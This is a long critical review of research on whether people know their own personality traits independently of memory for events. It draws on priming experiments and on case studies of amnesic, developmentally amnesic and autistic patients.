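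Klein also cites Sherman and Klein's second experiment as evidence that people update their trait summaries as they take in new behaviour, without going back to stored events. Students judged Bob in 3.8 seconds after one kind act and in 2.2 seconds after six, while the time they took to define a word fell by much less. This supports only part of the claim, because all six acts were very kind, so the students became faster at giving their opinion of Bob but had no reason to change it.

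### Sakaki's challenge and the reply

Sakaki (2007), in *Semantic self-knowledge and episodic self-knowledge*, reported that across three experiments, people recalled events from their own lives faster after thinking about a related trait than after thinking about an unrelated trait, reading a nonsense word, thinking about their mother or retrieving general knowledge. Sakaki concluded that memory links trait knowledge to events.

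Klein, Robertson and colleagues (2008) replied in *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge*. They argued that Sakaki had misunderstood their position, left out much of the evidence against her own, and used procedures they had explicitly warned against because the results are ambiguous.

Some of Sakaki's comparisons are ambiguous. People may recall an event faster after seeing a real trait word than after a nonsense word simply because the real word has already made them think about the trait's meaning. Klein and Loftus used the definition task to avoid this problem. The comparison with one's mother is harder to explain this way, since thinking about her character should also bring trait meanings to mind.

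But the two sides are also arguing about different things. Klein claims that people can judge their traits without retrieving events. Sakaki's results show that knowledge of traits and memories of events are linked, as do the contradicting memories in the 2001 experiments. A person might still be able to use one without the other, just as the smell of a kitchen may remind someone of a recipe he could have recited anyway. If Sakaki is right, the priming studies become much weaker evidence for independence, but independence could still be true. Neuropsychologists continue to cite the studies cautiously. For example, Stendardi, Giacometti Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Who am I really*, take them to suggest "some degree of functional independence".

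### Why healthy participants cannot settle it

Klein, Babey and Sherman also looked for evidence that did not depend on a failure to find priming. They timed 12 students separately on judging whether traits described them and on recalling incidents involving those traits. Recall was fastest for very descriptive traits, slower for moderately descriptive ones and slowest for undescriptive ones. Judgements were slowest for moderately descriptive traits and faster for those at either extreme. The researchers argued that the two sets of times would rise and fall together if one memory system governed both tasks. Because they did not, the researchers concluded that there must be two systems.

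The researchers reported no statistical test of that final speeding-up, however, and in their earlier experiment with 19 students the same difference (2.6 seconds against 2.3) was not reliable. Middling traits might also take longest for a simpler reason. "Am I tidy?" is a hard question for someone who is tidy about half the time, whether she consults a summary or memories of her desk, so the delay could come from deciding on an answer. The researchers acknowledge that even if their argument succeeds, it does not identify the two systems.

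All of these experiments share this difficulty. The woman in the invented example has both her four memories and her average of 7, so either account can explain either result. If judging herself does not speed up her recall, a defender of the exemplar account can say that the memories were activated too weakly to produce a measurable effect, or that the control task activated them too. If it does, a defender of the summary account can say that she consulted the average and that this also activated the memories. More precise timing would not remove the ambiguity, which is why Klein and colleagues argue for also testing patients with amnesia.

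## Two patients whose personality had not changed: W.J. and D.B.

One such patient, W.J., was an 18-year-old college student who temporarily lost her memories after a fall and concussion in 1995, in the first week of her second quarter. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom tested her while she was amnesic and again after her memory returned, and reported the results in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996).

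### W.J.'s missing months

A hospital brain scan showed nothing abnormal. But five days after the fall, W.J. could not recall any event from the previous six or seven months, roughly her whole time at college. Her memory for earlier events was patchy, with gaps going back about four years. She still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends, but she could not remember sitting in a class or doing anything with her friends.

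To measure the loss, the researchers read W.J. 24 common words, such as "lonely", "river" and "run", and gave her a minute with each to recall a related event from any time in her life. She recalled one event from the past year and none from the past six months. Among three healthy students, 65% of the events came from the past year. W.J. might have preferred older memories, so the researchers repeated the test and asked only for events from the past six months. She recalled none, while the other students recalled one for 96% of the words. This is slightly odd, because she seemed able to form new memories except for about 45 minutes after the fall, so she should have recalled something from the days since. She may have thought the question was about the time before the accident. Four weeks later she did as well as the others, and 83% of her events came from the past year.

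W.J. rated herself on 80 trait words in both sessions, each time describing what she had been like since arriving at college. The two sets of ratings correlated at .74, compared with .78 for two healthy women. Her ratings during the amnesia correlated at .65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the two healthy women and their boyfriends. She accepted 19 unflattering descriptions, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, including "sociable" and "polite", so she did not only flatter herself.

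W.J.'s opinion of herself hardly changed when her memories came back. Nobody can find out whether patients such as K.C., whose memories never came back, would have rated themselves differently with their memories restored.

But she could still remember much of her life before college. She might have known nothing about her college self and instead described herself as she had been in high school, when she was presumably quite similar. To check for this, the researchers also asked her in the first session to rate herself as she had been in high school. If she was guessing from high school, those ratings should have predicted her later, fully informed description of herself at college about as well as her amnesic description did. The correlation was .53 for the high school ratings and .74 for the amnesic description. W.J. therefore seems to have known something about how she had been at college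 that she could not have inferred from her memories of high school.

The test is clever, but its result is not very secure. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a probability of about .09. W.J. also rated her high-school self just after her college self, so she may have looked for contrasts she would not otherwise have mentioned. A more direct check would be to correlate the two questionnaires she filled in that day, which should be nearly identical if she was guessing, but the paper doesn't report that correlation. She had also spent five days at college since the accident, where she could observe herself and listen to her friends. Her boyfriend could not settle the matter either, because they had been a couple for three and a half years and he had known her in high school too.

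In 1996, Klein and colleagues accepted that W.J. might have relied on older memories. By 2010, Klein and Gangi were calling this "unlikely", based on the same comparison. The earlier judgement seems fairer.

### D.B.'s missing lifetime

D.B. could not draw on memories of an earlier period. Klein and colleagues report that paramedics found him without a pulse in November 1999 and revived him, and that doctors presumed the lack of oxygen had damaged his brain. A scan soon afterwards showed no acute abnormality, but another about four months later suggested that his brain had shrunk slightly. He left hospital after a few weeks to live in his daughter's care.

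The researchers tested him about two months after the heart attack, alongside two healthy people of similar age and education. He could repeat six digits immediately, which is normal. But he recalled only the last three words from a longer list, and he did no better than chance at recognizing which words had been on a list.

On the cue-word test, D.B. had two minutes for each of 24 words, with prompts whenever an answer was too general. The two healthy participants recalled a specific event for every word, while D.B. recalled none. He gave answers for six words, but his family judged these to be confabulations, false memories put together from fragments of his distant past. This is a small reason for caution, because he evidently kept some pieces of events, and those might inform his judgement of his own personality even if he could never assemble them into a memory.

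His general knowledge had suffered too, though less. He answered 42% of 36 questions about his own life, such as the names of teachers and old addresses, and did worst on questions about recent years. He knew where he was born but not when. He could give a detailed account of the American Civil War, but he said that British explorers had discovered the Americas around 1812.

| Test | D.B. | Healthy participants |
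|---|---|---|
| Events recalled for 24 cue words | 0 | 24 |
| Questions about own life answered correctly | 42% | 92% |
| Animals, fruits and similar items named per minute | 8.75 | 14.12 |
| Self-ratings, correlation between sessions | .69 | .74 |
| Self-ratings, correlation with child's ratings | .64 | .62 |
| Ratings of own child, correlation between sessions | .58 | .90 |
| Ratings of own child, correlation with child's self-ratings | .23 | .61 |

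D.B. did about as well as the healthy participants only on the two rows about his own personality. Klein and Gangi later gave the healthy parents' agreement with their children as .57, which doesn't change the conclusion. The interval around D.B.'s .64 is about .46 to .77, so he might know himself somewhat less well or somewhat better than the healthy participants know themselves.

Self-flattery explains little of this agreement. His self-ratings agreed much less (.30) with the other families' descriptions of their own parents, and he said that 14 unflattering traits, including prejudiced, sad and ungrateful, described him at least somewhat.

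The memory tests upset D.B. so much that the researchers had to stop several times to let him recover, but he seemed to enjoy rating his personality and volunteered reasons for his answers. All his remarks were generalisations, such as "I always try to be considerate to others," and none described a specific occasion. Someone consulting a summary of their personality would talk this way, although trying to be considerate is as much a value as a trait.

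### His daughter's personality

Other researchers had reported amnesic patients who still knew what other people were like, so D.B. might have kept a general knowledge of people that included himself. Klein and colleagues had him rate his daughter on the same 60 words, and she rated herself. Their ratings correlated at only .23, with an interval from about −.03 to .46. That interval barely touches the one for his self-ratings, so the choice of words is unlikely to explain the difference.

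His answers about her were also less consistent, which by itself lowers a correlation. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the rater's own consistency. This raises D.B.'s correlation from .23 to .30 and the healthy parents' from .61 to .64, so inconsistency explains very little of the gap.

His knowledge of his daughter may have been out of date. She was 48, and he had lost more facts about recent years than about early ones. If he was describing her as she had been at 20, his ratings could have been quite accurate for that age, but nobody asked her to rate her younger self.

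The daughter's ratings were also the standard for both tests. If she saw her father more clearly than herself, D.B. would appear not to know her even if he knew her well. A questionnaire about her from a husband or close friend would have tested this. A second informant would also have helped in checking D.B.'s self-ratings, since he and his daughter may simply have shared a family view of him.

### Within semantic memory or beyond it

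Klein and colleagues had expected D.B. to have trouble describing himself. Earlier patients had lost their memory for events but kept most of their general knowledge, so their cases fitted the idea that trait knowledge belongs to semantic memory but didn't really test it. D.B. had damage to both kinds of memory, so his knowledge of his own traits should have been impaired if the idea was right.

Since D.B. had no such trouble, they considered two explanations. Semantic memory might contain a separate compartment for knowledge of people, which the damage had missed, or trait self-knowledge might be independent of both episodic and semantic memory. They leaned towards the second because D.B. knew so little about his own history and his daughter's character, both of which a compartment for knowledge of people should cover. But they accepted that their results could not rule out the first.

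Klein and colleagues were less tentative two years later, in their 2004 paper. They described a "proprietary database" for personality traits, which they now placed inside semantic memory as a distinct subsystem. By then they had evidence from two more patients, but nothing new about D.B. Klein has since divided semantic self-knowledge into at least two subsystems, one for facts such as a person's age and one for traits.

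This disagreement is partly about words, because "I am stubborn" is semantic memory by the usual definition, however the brain stores it. The more important question is whether the brain stores it separately from facts like one's year of birth. D.B. is weaker evidence for separate storage than he first appears, because his general knowledge was only partly damaged. He understood the questions and all 60 trait words. Partial damage might well spare what a person knows best, and few people know anything better than their own character, after using that knowledge every day for decades.

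The tests of facts and traits also made different demands. D.B. had to name a childhood friend unaided, but to rate his own stubbornness he only had to read the word and circle one of four answers. Patients with memory problems often do better when they don't have to produce the answer themselves, so the format may explain some of the contrast between his 42% on facts and his normal performance on traits. Multiple-choice questions about his life would have made a fairer comparison. This objection doesn't apply to his ratings of his daughter, because he rated her on the same questionnaire he used for himself. That makes the .23 the study's best evidence for something specific to the self.

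### What one patient can prove

With only two healthy participants, it is hard to say how abnormal any of D.B.'s scores were. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out the usual test for comparing one patient with a small group:

t = (patient's score − group average) / (group standard deviation × √((n + 1)/n))

Here n is the number of people in the group. When D.B. named animals, fruits and other items, he averaged 8.75 a minute, and the healthy pair averaged 14.12 with a standard deviation of 2.30. This gives t = −5.37 / (2.30 × 1.22), or about −1.91. With only one degree of freedom, the probability is about .15, so we would expect about 15% of healthy people like him to score even lower. To reach the conventional 5% level against two people, he would have had to score nearly eight standard deviations below their average. A larger group would give a better estimate of what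 is normal, but Rittmo and McIntosh point out that such tests would still often miss real deficits, because healthy people's scores vary however large the group is.

The same shortage affects the claim that D.B.'s self-knowledge was normal. *Intra-individual measures of association in neuropsychology* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2004) presents methods for comparing a patient's correlation with those of a control group. But the study of D.B. gives only a single figure, .62, for the two healthy families, so a reader cannot tell whether both were near .62 or one was at .45 and the other at .79. Nobody knows how well D.B. agreed with his daughter before his heart attack, either.

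Some of his results are clear without statistics. He recalled no events, while the other two recalled 24 each, and healthy, educated men know what year they were born. His case therefore establishes that a person can describe his character accurately without being able to recall events from his life. One patient is enough to show that this is possible.

When a patient loses one ability and keeps another, which neuropsychologists call a dissociation, this doesn't by itself show that the two abilities depend on separate systems. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that the lost ability may only have been more vulnerable. He cites experiments by Karl Lashley in which rats could still run a simple maze after losing as much as half of their cortex, while losing more than 15% seriously disturbed their running of a complex one. This doesn't show that rats have a separate system for simple mazes.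 Similarly, D.B. may have kept knowledge of his own traits and lost knowledge of his daughter's because knowledge of another person is more fragile.

*Impaired personal trait knowledge, but spared other-person trait knowledge* (Marquine, Grilli and colleagues, 2016) describes a patient with the opposite pattern, who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. This case makes it much less likely that other people's traits are simply harder to know, because the patient should then have lost that knowledge first. In Davies's view, even two opposite patients do not prove that the systems are separate; they only make this the best available explanation. A patient may also perform a task in an unusual way after an injury. D.B., for instance, might have imagined how he would act and based his ratings on that.

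In 1996, Klein and colleagues hoped to find a different counterpart to W.J., someone who could remember her whole life but could not say what she was like. Marquine's patient does not clearly fit that description, because the contrast in that case is between two kinds of trait knowledge, not between knowledge of traits and memory of events.

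## What amnesic patients draw on when they describe themselves

A patient's ratings may show that he knows what he is like, but they don't show what comes to mind when he answers. D.B. volunteered a few reasons, all generalisations. To learn more, psychologists have asked other amnesic patients to complete sentences beginning "I am" in their own words, and then say what supports each one.

### P.J.M.'s facts

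P.J.M. was a 35-year-old academic when a bicycle accident in 2005 left her in a coma for several weeks. Rathbone, Moulin and Conway (2009) report in *Autobiographical memory and amnesia* that she lost about 18 months of memories from before the accident. During those months she had decided to have a second child, given birth and moved house. She could work out that the family must have moved because they needed more space, but she could not remember deciding to move.

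She believed she remembered her life before those months, yet she did poorly when the researchers asked for specific events. Given 20 common nouns, she had no memory for seven, and only three of her 13 answers described a single event. The word "restaurant" reminded her of many restaurants but no particular occasion. In a standard interview, she could not recall any incident from secondary school, though she knew roughly as many facts from her school years as from other periods.

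The researchers then gave her the I Am Memory Task, in which people write four statements about themselves and eight memories to go with each. P.J.M. wrote that she was a mum, active, academic and the survivor of an accident. She produced 15 of a possible 32 memories, and most were facts she knew about her life. She noticed this herself, saying "I have those *facts* I can tell you, not 'memories'". For example, she knew that her first caving trip was to Swildon's Hole and that her future husband was there, but she could not describe any memory of the trip.

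P.J.M. also dated each memory and gave the age at which each statement had become important to who she was. Most of the memories came from within five years of that age, as they did for 12 healthy women. Rathbone and colleagues take this as a sign that the self organises facts in the same way as memories of events. But the pattern may arise because a fact about being an academic will usually date from after someone became one, and because P.J.M. had been a mother and an accident survivor too briefly for memories linked to those roles to spread over many years, as the researchers acknowledge.

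She said that she had never felt her identity was missing, even just after the accident. On a longer test that asks for 20 statements, she gave 12, including that she was a worrier and a lovely person. The study shows that she could describe herself, but it includes no ratings from people who knew her, so it can't establish whether her descriptions were accurate. Some of them, such as being a mother and having survived an accident, are facts about her life more than traits.

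Other patients with retrograde amnesia have found self-description harder. S.A. had no trouble completing "I am" statements, but none of those about her current identity described her psychologically. In *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) tested S.G. after he had suffered a lack of oxygen. He was less certain of his traits than healthy people were of theirs.

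### Four kinds of personal knowledge

P.J.M. referred to single occasions, old routines and long periods of her life as facts. All of these count as personal semantic memory, which Louis Renoult and colleagues divided into four kinds in 2012. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Resemblance to episodic memory | Resemblance to general semantic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobiographical facts | "I taught in Leeds for ten years" | Concerns one person's past, often at a known time and place | Requires no reliving of the past |
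| Repeated events | "We went camping every August" | May bring back places, people and sights | Merges many occasions into one description |
| Self-knowledge | "I am stubborn" | Concerns oneself | Has no date or place |
| Autobiographically significant concepts | Knowing who a singer is and thinking at once of the friend who took you to hear her | Brings a particular memory to mind | Includes facts that anyone could know |

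Only the third kind includes trait self-knowledge, along with other parts of a person's self-image. The fourth kind is easy to overlook because it seems impersonal. Rathbone and colleagues cite evidence that patients with semantic dementia, which erodes general knowledge, know more about celebrities who are personally significant to them than about others.

The four kinds differ in how closely they resemble episodic memory. *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing* (Tanguay, Johnen and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews suggesting that remembering repeated events involves brain activity similar to that of episodic memory, while autobiographical facts are more like general knowledge. Researchers usually regard self-knowledge as the most abstract of the four.

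### Knowledge close to experience

Grilli and Verfaellie (2014), in *Personal semantic memory*, reviewed studies of people with lasting amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobe. They concluded that people need this region to retrieve autobiographical facts, though less than to retrieve events, and do not need it to retrieve their traits or roles.

Grilli and Verfaellie explain the difference by how closely the knowledge is tied to experience. Someone who says that she taught in Leeds for ten years may think of a particular school, a bus route and the years when her children were small. They call such knowledge "experience-near". Knowing that one is stubborn isn't tied to a particular place or time in this way, so the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, could store it without help from the medial temporal lobe. This would explain why D.B. rated his own character normally but could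 answer fewer than half the questions about his life. Trait knowledge may still depend on other parts of the temporal lobe, since at least one patient has lost it after temporal damage.

In *Evidence of Impaired Remote Experience-near Semantic Memory in Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, Grilli, Sabharwal-Siddiqi and colleagues found that patients had trouble with experience-near knowledge even when they had acquired it long ago. The researchers asked about concepts from the distant past that the participants no longer used, as well as concepts still in use. The finding suggests that even very old autobiographical facts may depend on the medial temporal lobe, rather than only fairly new ones. It needs repeating, because the study compared only four patients with eight healthy people.

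Grilli and Verfaellie make a similar distinction for new learning. Learning new facts about one's life probably depends on the medial temporal lobe, although they consider it unclear how much. People can apparently learn new things about their traits, roles and beliefs without it. If so, a patient could in principle learn that he had become irritable but not the name of his new street.

### What people say in support of their traits

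Rathbone and colleagues suggested an experiment in which people would write five "I am" statements and spend two minutes justifying each one. Someone who calls herself generous might give a generalisation, such as that she always spends a lot on presents, or an event, such as that she once gave up a Saturday to help her boyfriend move house.

A similar 2015 study, by the same two psychologists as the 2014 review, compared amnesic patients with healthy people. In the first part, participants explained in their own words what supported their statements about themselves. Both groups relied mainly on personal semantic memory, especially autobiographical facts. In the second part, the researchers asked directly for specific events, which the healthy participants mostly supplied and the patients did not.

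So the healthy participants could recall relevant events but made little use of them until someone asked. This fits the summary account, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the reasons people give for a judgement are not necessarily what produced it. A generalisation is also a better reason than a single event. One Saturday spent carrying boxes is little evidence that a person is generous, so a sensible speaker would mention her usual behaviour even if she had thought of the Saturday first.

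The patients also offered less personal semantic memory than the healthy participants, and the gap was larger when they justified traits than when they justified roles. This is compatible with the 2014 review's finding that people can retrieve their traits without the medial temporal lobe, because knowing a trait is a different task from justifying it. A patient may know that he is generous but struggle to justify it, because doing so requires experience-near facts about what he tends to do and for whom.

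Roles are probably easier to support than traits because they involve specific facts. A man who says he is a father can add that he has two daughters and give their names. If he says he is a patient man, he has to search his life for facts that show it. Amnesic patients might also give shorter answers to any open question, perhaps because they lose track of what they have already said. That could explain the overall shortfall, but not, by itself, why it was larger for traits than for roles.

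### Life chapters

People also explain who they are by describing long stretches of their lives. In *The Properties of Personal Semantics*, Tanguay, Thériault and colleagues (2026) add these life chapters, such as "Finding my chosen family", to the list of personal semantic memories. Martin Conway, one of the psychologists who studied P.J.M., developed a model that places such periods near the top of a hierarchy, with general events below them and specific events at the bottom. Rathbone and colleagues suggest that P.J.M. had lost access to much of the bottom level and based her sense of who she was on the levels above. She knew, for instance, that she had worked in France, lived there in her own flat and driven to work in a white Citroën.

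Rathbone and colleagues describe P.S., a man who became amnesic after a stroke in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. When interviewed about his past, he could not recall a single event from any period. He believed he was on shore leave from the wartime navy and often mentioned blackouts and food rationing, though he had left the navy at least 43 years before his amnesia began. He evidently still knew a good deal about his life as a sailor but did not know that it was over.

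Patients with milder losses can do much better. Davis, in *Do episodic & semantic autobiographical memory contribute to self-continuity?*, interviewed three amnesic men aged 54 to 68 about their life stories and their sense of remaining the same person, and compared them with 19 healthy men. Davis concluded that the patients had kept their narrative identity, the understanding of oneself that comes from a connected life story. But all three had relatively good semantic memory for their own lives, so the result may not apply to someone like D.B., who had also lost many of the facts.

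The story may also come partly from other people. According to Rathbone and colleagues, a study by Medved and Brockmeier found that amnesic patients felt strongly that they were still themselves, and that they filled gaps by adopting other people's memories of them or by speculating. P.J.M.'s memories of being a mother included not knowing at first that her younger child was hers, which somebody presumably had to tell her.

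### A third kind of memory or a continuum

Early researchers treated personal semantic memory as part of semantic memory. The main argument for making it a third category, raised by D.B.'s case, is that brain damage can affect knowledge of oneself, of other people and of the world to different degrees.

The evidence for separating personal semantic memory from episodic and general semantic memory is also evidence against treating it as a single category. If people need the medial temporal lobe to retrieve autobiographical facts but not to retrieve knowledge of their traits, this third category would have to be divided into at least two.

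On a continuum view, personal knowledge lies between general knowledge and memory for events, with some kinds closer to one end than the other. Some of the support comes from scalp recordings of the brain's electrical response to words. One part of that response, the late positive component, tends to be larger when people recollect something. Tanguay and colleagues (2021) explain that earlier studies of young adults found it was largest when people tried to recognise words they had seen before, smaller when they judged their own traits and smallest when they used general knowledge. It was also larger when people judged their past or future traits than their present ones. Answering "Was I shy at school?" may therefore draw more on memory for events than answering "Am I shy?" does.

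The 2021 study compared 28 young adults with 26 older ones. In the older group, this component no longer distinguished the three kinds of memory, although the differences were clearer in people with better episodic memory. This result fits poorly with the idea of three fixed systems. But such responses generally weaken with age, so the differences may have become too small to detect.

In a priming experiment, people judged whether a statement was true and then recalled a specific event from their past. Judging a personal fact helped them recall the event more than judging a general fact did. The effect differed between personal facts tied to a context, such as repeated events, and context-free ones, such as traits. These results also suggest that personal knowledge is linked to memory for events, and that the link varies with the kind of knowledge.

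P.J.M.'s first caving trip illustrates a problem with using a single scale. The trip happened once, at a known place and with a known companion, so her knowledge of it is as specific as any episodic memory. Yet she knew about it only as a fact. Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that Jon, the man with developmental amnesia, also knew that many events in his life had happened but could recollect very few of them. When researchers scanned him, his hippocampus was more active for the events he remembered than for those he only knew about. If memories can be specific without being relived, specificity and reliving need separate scales.

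The component process view allows for this because it holds that all these kinds of memory use much the same mental processes and brain regions, but to different extents. Reliving an event might be one such process, and combining scattered details into a description another. Its weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result unless researchers say in advance which processes a task requires.

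In a 2026 paper, Tanguay and colleagues asked 240 adults to list the features of everyday concepts. Half described the concept in general ("a family") and half described their own ("my family"). In a second study, 124 people did both, using different concepts for each. The researchers predicted that personal descriptions would require people to combine more details, and more varied ones, because brain scans had sometimes shown more hippocampal activity for personal than for general knowledge. People did list more features for personal concepts, such as their own families and bedrooms, and those features were further apart in meaning. Even so, the two sets of features overlapped by about 46%, so people describing their own families drew on much of what they would say about any family.

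Everyone in the final samples was neurologically healthy, and the studies did not measure brain activity, so the role of the hippocampus remains an inference. But the same paper cites earlier work in which people with damage to both hippocampi listed fewer features than healthy people even for general concepts, and their features were closer in meaning. Amnesic patients may therefore have trouble justifying their traits partly because they have trouble assembling details about anything. Giving patients both versions of the task would help separate the two explanations. A general difficulty should shorten both lists, while a special problem with personal knowledge should shorten the "my family" list more.

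## People who have never had normal memory for events

Like anyone who becomes amnesic late in life, D.B. had decades of normal memory in which to learn about his own personality. Such cases show that people can keep and use knowledge of their traits without remembering events, but not that they can acquire that knowledge without such memories.

Klein and colleagues (2004) describe two ways a person might learn about his own personality. He might form an opinion of himself while events are happening, which requires holding each one in mind only briefly, or he might form it later by looking back over events he remembers. If looking back is essential, someone who has never been able to do it should grow up with little idea of his own character. Researchers have tested this with three people who have developmental amnesia and a man with autism.

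### H.C.'s past, present and future selves

H.C. was born prematurely and probably had trouble breathing soon afterwards. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* reports that her hippocampus is 30% smaller than normal on both sides, though an earlier estimate was closer to 50%. Some structures connected to it are missing or misrouted, which suggests that her brain developed abnormally before birth. She has therefore probably never remembered events normally. She finished high school, went to college for two years and has held several jobs. According to *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, she has formed a normal number of close relationships and was engaged at 23.

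Halilova (2019), in *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia*, tested H.C. when she was 30. On a ten-item questionnaire covering the Big Five traits, H.C. rated herself as she was then, as she had been five years earlier and as she expected to be in five years. Halilova added up the differences between H.C.'s present and past ratings and, separately, between her present and future ratings. Twenty-four healthy people of similar age completed the same questionnaire. Six months later H.C. repeated it online, and Halilova compared her with 100 other people, 98 of them women.

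| | Change over the past five years | Change expected over the next five |
|---|---|---|
| H.C., first session | 17 | 4 |
| 24 healthy people, average | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| H.C., six months later | 14 | 4 |
| 100 healthy people, average | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Healthy people tend to think that they have changed more than they are going to. One proposed explanation is that imagining the future is harder than remembering the past, and people mistake this difficulty for a sign that little will change. If so, H.C. should expect more change in the future than she reports in the past, because she imagines the future better than she remembers the past. But she reported more past change than she expected in the future, by 13 points in the first session and 10 in the second, compared with healthy averages of 4 and 1.8. Halilova found no significant difference from the healthy groups (p = .19 and .14), though these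 probabilities imply that fewer than one healthy person in ten would show so large a gap.

H.C.'s ratings in the two sessions correlated at .81. On a second questionnaire, she rated how popular, lonely and so on she had been at school, was now and would be later, and these ratings correlated at .97. Her ratings of her past self resembled her present ones only weakly to moderately, so she was not simply copying her present self into the past. Halilova suggests that H.C. draws on a general picture of each period of her life.

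But no relative or friend rated H.C., so these figures show only that her self-ratings were reliable, not that they were accurate. Her parents could have checked her account of school, and a partner who met her as an adult could have rated her present personality.

H.C. also gave little information when asked to describe herself in a paragraph. She listed general qualities, such as being friendly and loyal, while healthy adults tended to add circumstances, as in "introverted, especially in new situations". Halilova had not published these observations separately and treats them as preliminary, but they fit the earlier finding that amnesic patients have trouble supporting their traits with facts about their lives.

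### Valentine and Jocelyn

In *Functional independence within the self-memory system*, Picard, Mayor-Dubois and colleagues (2013) involved relatives in their study of two patients, Valentine and Jocelyn, who had suffered brain injuries as newborns and had severe shrinkage of the hippocampus on both sides. Both had great difficulty learning about events, and neither had any sense of recollection on a memory test that asked about it. Valentine's general knowledge and knowledge of facts about the past were normal. Jocelyn, who also had damage to the cortex next to the hippocampus, was impaired on both.

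Both patients completed a standard questionnaire on how people see themselves, and their mothers checked the answers. The results were generally within the normal range. Valentine might have learned about their own character the way people learn any other fact. This explanation is less plausible for Jocelyn, who was poor at learning facts, including personal ones. Jocelyn resembles D.B. in this respect, but never had a lifetime of normal memory to draw on.

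A person can score in the normal range and still describe himself inaccurately, as when a shy person thinks he is sociable. The mothers' checks help, although mothers may be generous judges. Both patients had a more positive view of themselves than healthy people did. H.C. apparently did too, scoring 28 out of 30 on a self-esteem questionnaire on which Halilova's 100 healthy participants averaged 19.

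Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and encouraging parents could explain these results. But we might also expect them if people forget their embarrassing moments before they can learn from them. D.B. accepted many unflattering descriptions of himself, perhaps because he had learned about his faults while he could still remember such moments. Nobody has tested this idea, but researchers could check whether people with developmental amnesia disagree with their informants mainly about unflattering traits.

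### R.J.'s traits, and his lemons and cows

R.J. was a 21-year-old man with autism and an IQ of 63 who had shown symptoms since he was about eight months old. He read and spelled competently and answered questions willingly. But when psychologists asked him to recall events from his own life, he did about as badly as people with amnesia from brain injuries. He rated himself on 26 traits by circling "not at all", "somewhat" or "definitely", and his mother and one of his teachers rated him too.

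In *Is there something special about the self?*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) then gave him 26 questions in the same format about animals, objects and foods, such as "Is a horse a large animal?" They compared his answers with those of three healthy boys whose average age, eleven and a half, was close to his mental age. The table combines the results for traits and for general knowledge.

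| Correlation | R.J. | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own traits, between sessions | .86 | .78 |
| Own traits, with mother's ratings | .56 | .50 |
| Own traits, with teacher's ratings | .49 | not tested |
| Animals, objects and foods, between sessions | .77 | not tested |
| Animals, objects and foods, with healthy boys' answers | .18 to .33 | .78 to .81 |

R.J. thought that a lemon was definitely a sweet fruit and that a cow was not at all a large animal. He gave much the same answers three weeks later, so he was not guessing. He could also handle the format, since he had done well with it when the questions were about his own character.

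However, the personality questionnaire was less likely to reveal a problem than the one about the world. Healthy boys agree closely about cows and lemons, so a boy with odd ideas stands out. Mothers and sons agree only moderately about the son's personality, so R.J. could know himself somewhat less well than other people know themselves, and the questionnaire might not detect it. With 26 traits, the 95% interval around his correlation of .56 with his mother runs from about .22 to .78. Even so, he agreed with his mother about himself much more than he agreed with the healthy boys about the world.

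A correlation of this size calls for caution, because one description applied to nearly everybody can correlate at over .5 with a real person's self-ratings. R.J.'s ratings of his mother, father and brother correlated with their self-ratings at .59, .52 and .48, but Klein and colleagues found that he had given all three the same rating on 17 of the 26 traits. His ratings of any two of them correlated at .75 or more, while the relatives' self-ratings correlated with one another at only .41 to .46.

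R.J. and his mother may have agreed about him only because both gave a stock description. But his self-ratings correlated at only about .40 with his ratings of his relatives, so he was not describing himself as he described them. He also circled "somewhat" for 11 of his own 26 traits but for only 10 of the 78 ratings he gave his family. Klein and colleagues think this is because he knew that his own behaviour varied with the situation but did not see the same in others. People also circle "somewhat" when they are unsure, though it would be odd for him to be less sure of himself than of his brother. Comparing his self-ratings with other mothers' descriptions of their sons, as in the study of D.B., would show how much of the .56 correlation with his own mother's ratings was specific to him.

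### How much they could remember

None of these four people is known to lack event memory entirely. H.C.'s hippocampus is small but present. On a questionnaire about everyday memory, her score for remembering past events was less than one standard deviation below the healthy average. That is weak evidence of preserved memory, because people can't easily judge how much they have forgotten, and laboratory tests have found clear impairments. Still, if she remembers even a handful of striking events, she could have drawn some conclusions about her personality from them. In Sherman and Klein's experiments, students seemed to form an impression of Bob's kindness after reading about a single striking act. But a handful of events would hardly cover every trait on a questionnaire.

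The doubt is greater with R.J. The first report on him, *Independence of episodic and semantic self-knowledge* (Klein, 1999), describes his access to personal experiences as "severely limited". By 2002 the description was that he could not retrieve episodic memories, and the 2004 paper returns to "great difficulty". The milder descriptions seem safer, since autism may make memories hard to retrieve without preventing them from forming. Something at home might still have reminded R.J. of an experience he could not recall for a psychologist.

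A larger study gives some support to this worry. In *Personality traits, autobiographical memory and knowledge of self and others*, Robinson, Howlin and Russell (2017) asked 24 autistic people aged 11 to 18 and 24 others to name traits they showed in various settings, such as at school or with family, and then to recall an occasion when they had shown one of those traits. The autistic group named fewer traits but recalled as many specific events, though they needed more prompting to begin and gave fewer emotional and sensory details. This is nearly the reverse of R.J.'s pattern, but it doesn't contradict his results, because naming traits unaided is harder than rating a list and everyone in the study had an IQ of at least 70. It does mean that we can't generalize from R.J. to autistic people as a whole, or from autism to amnesia.

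### What their families may have told them

People with developmental amnesia can learn facts, including facts about their own characters. *When the extended hippocampal system is of no need for context-free memory* describes one who acquired normal or better general knowledge despite severely impaired memory for events. A boy with the condition whose mother tells him every week that he is stubborn can learn this as he learns other facts. If he later describes himself as stubborn, he will agree with his mother because he learned it from her.

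He would still have learned them without remembering events, so this possibility weakens only the further claim that he worked them out from his own behaviour, not the main conclusion.

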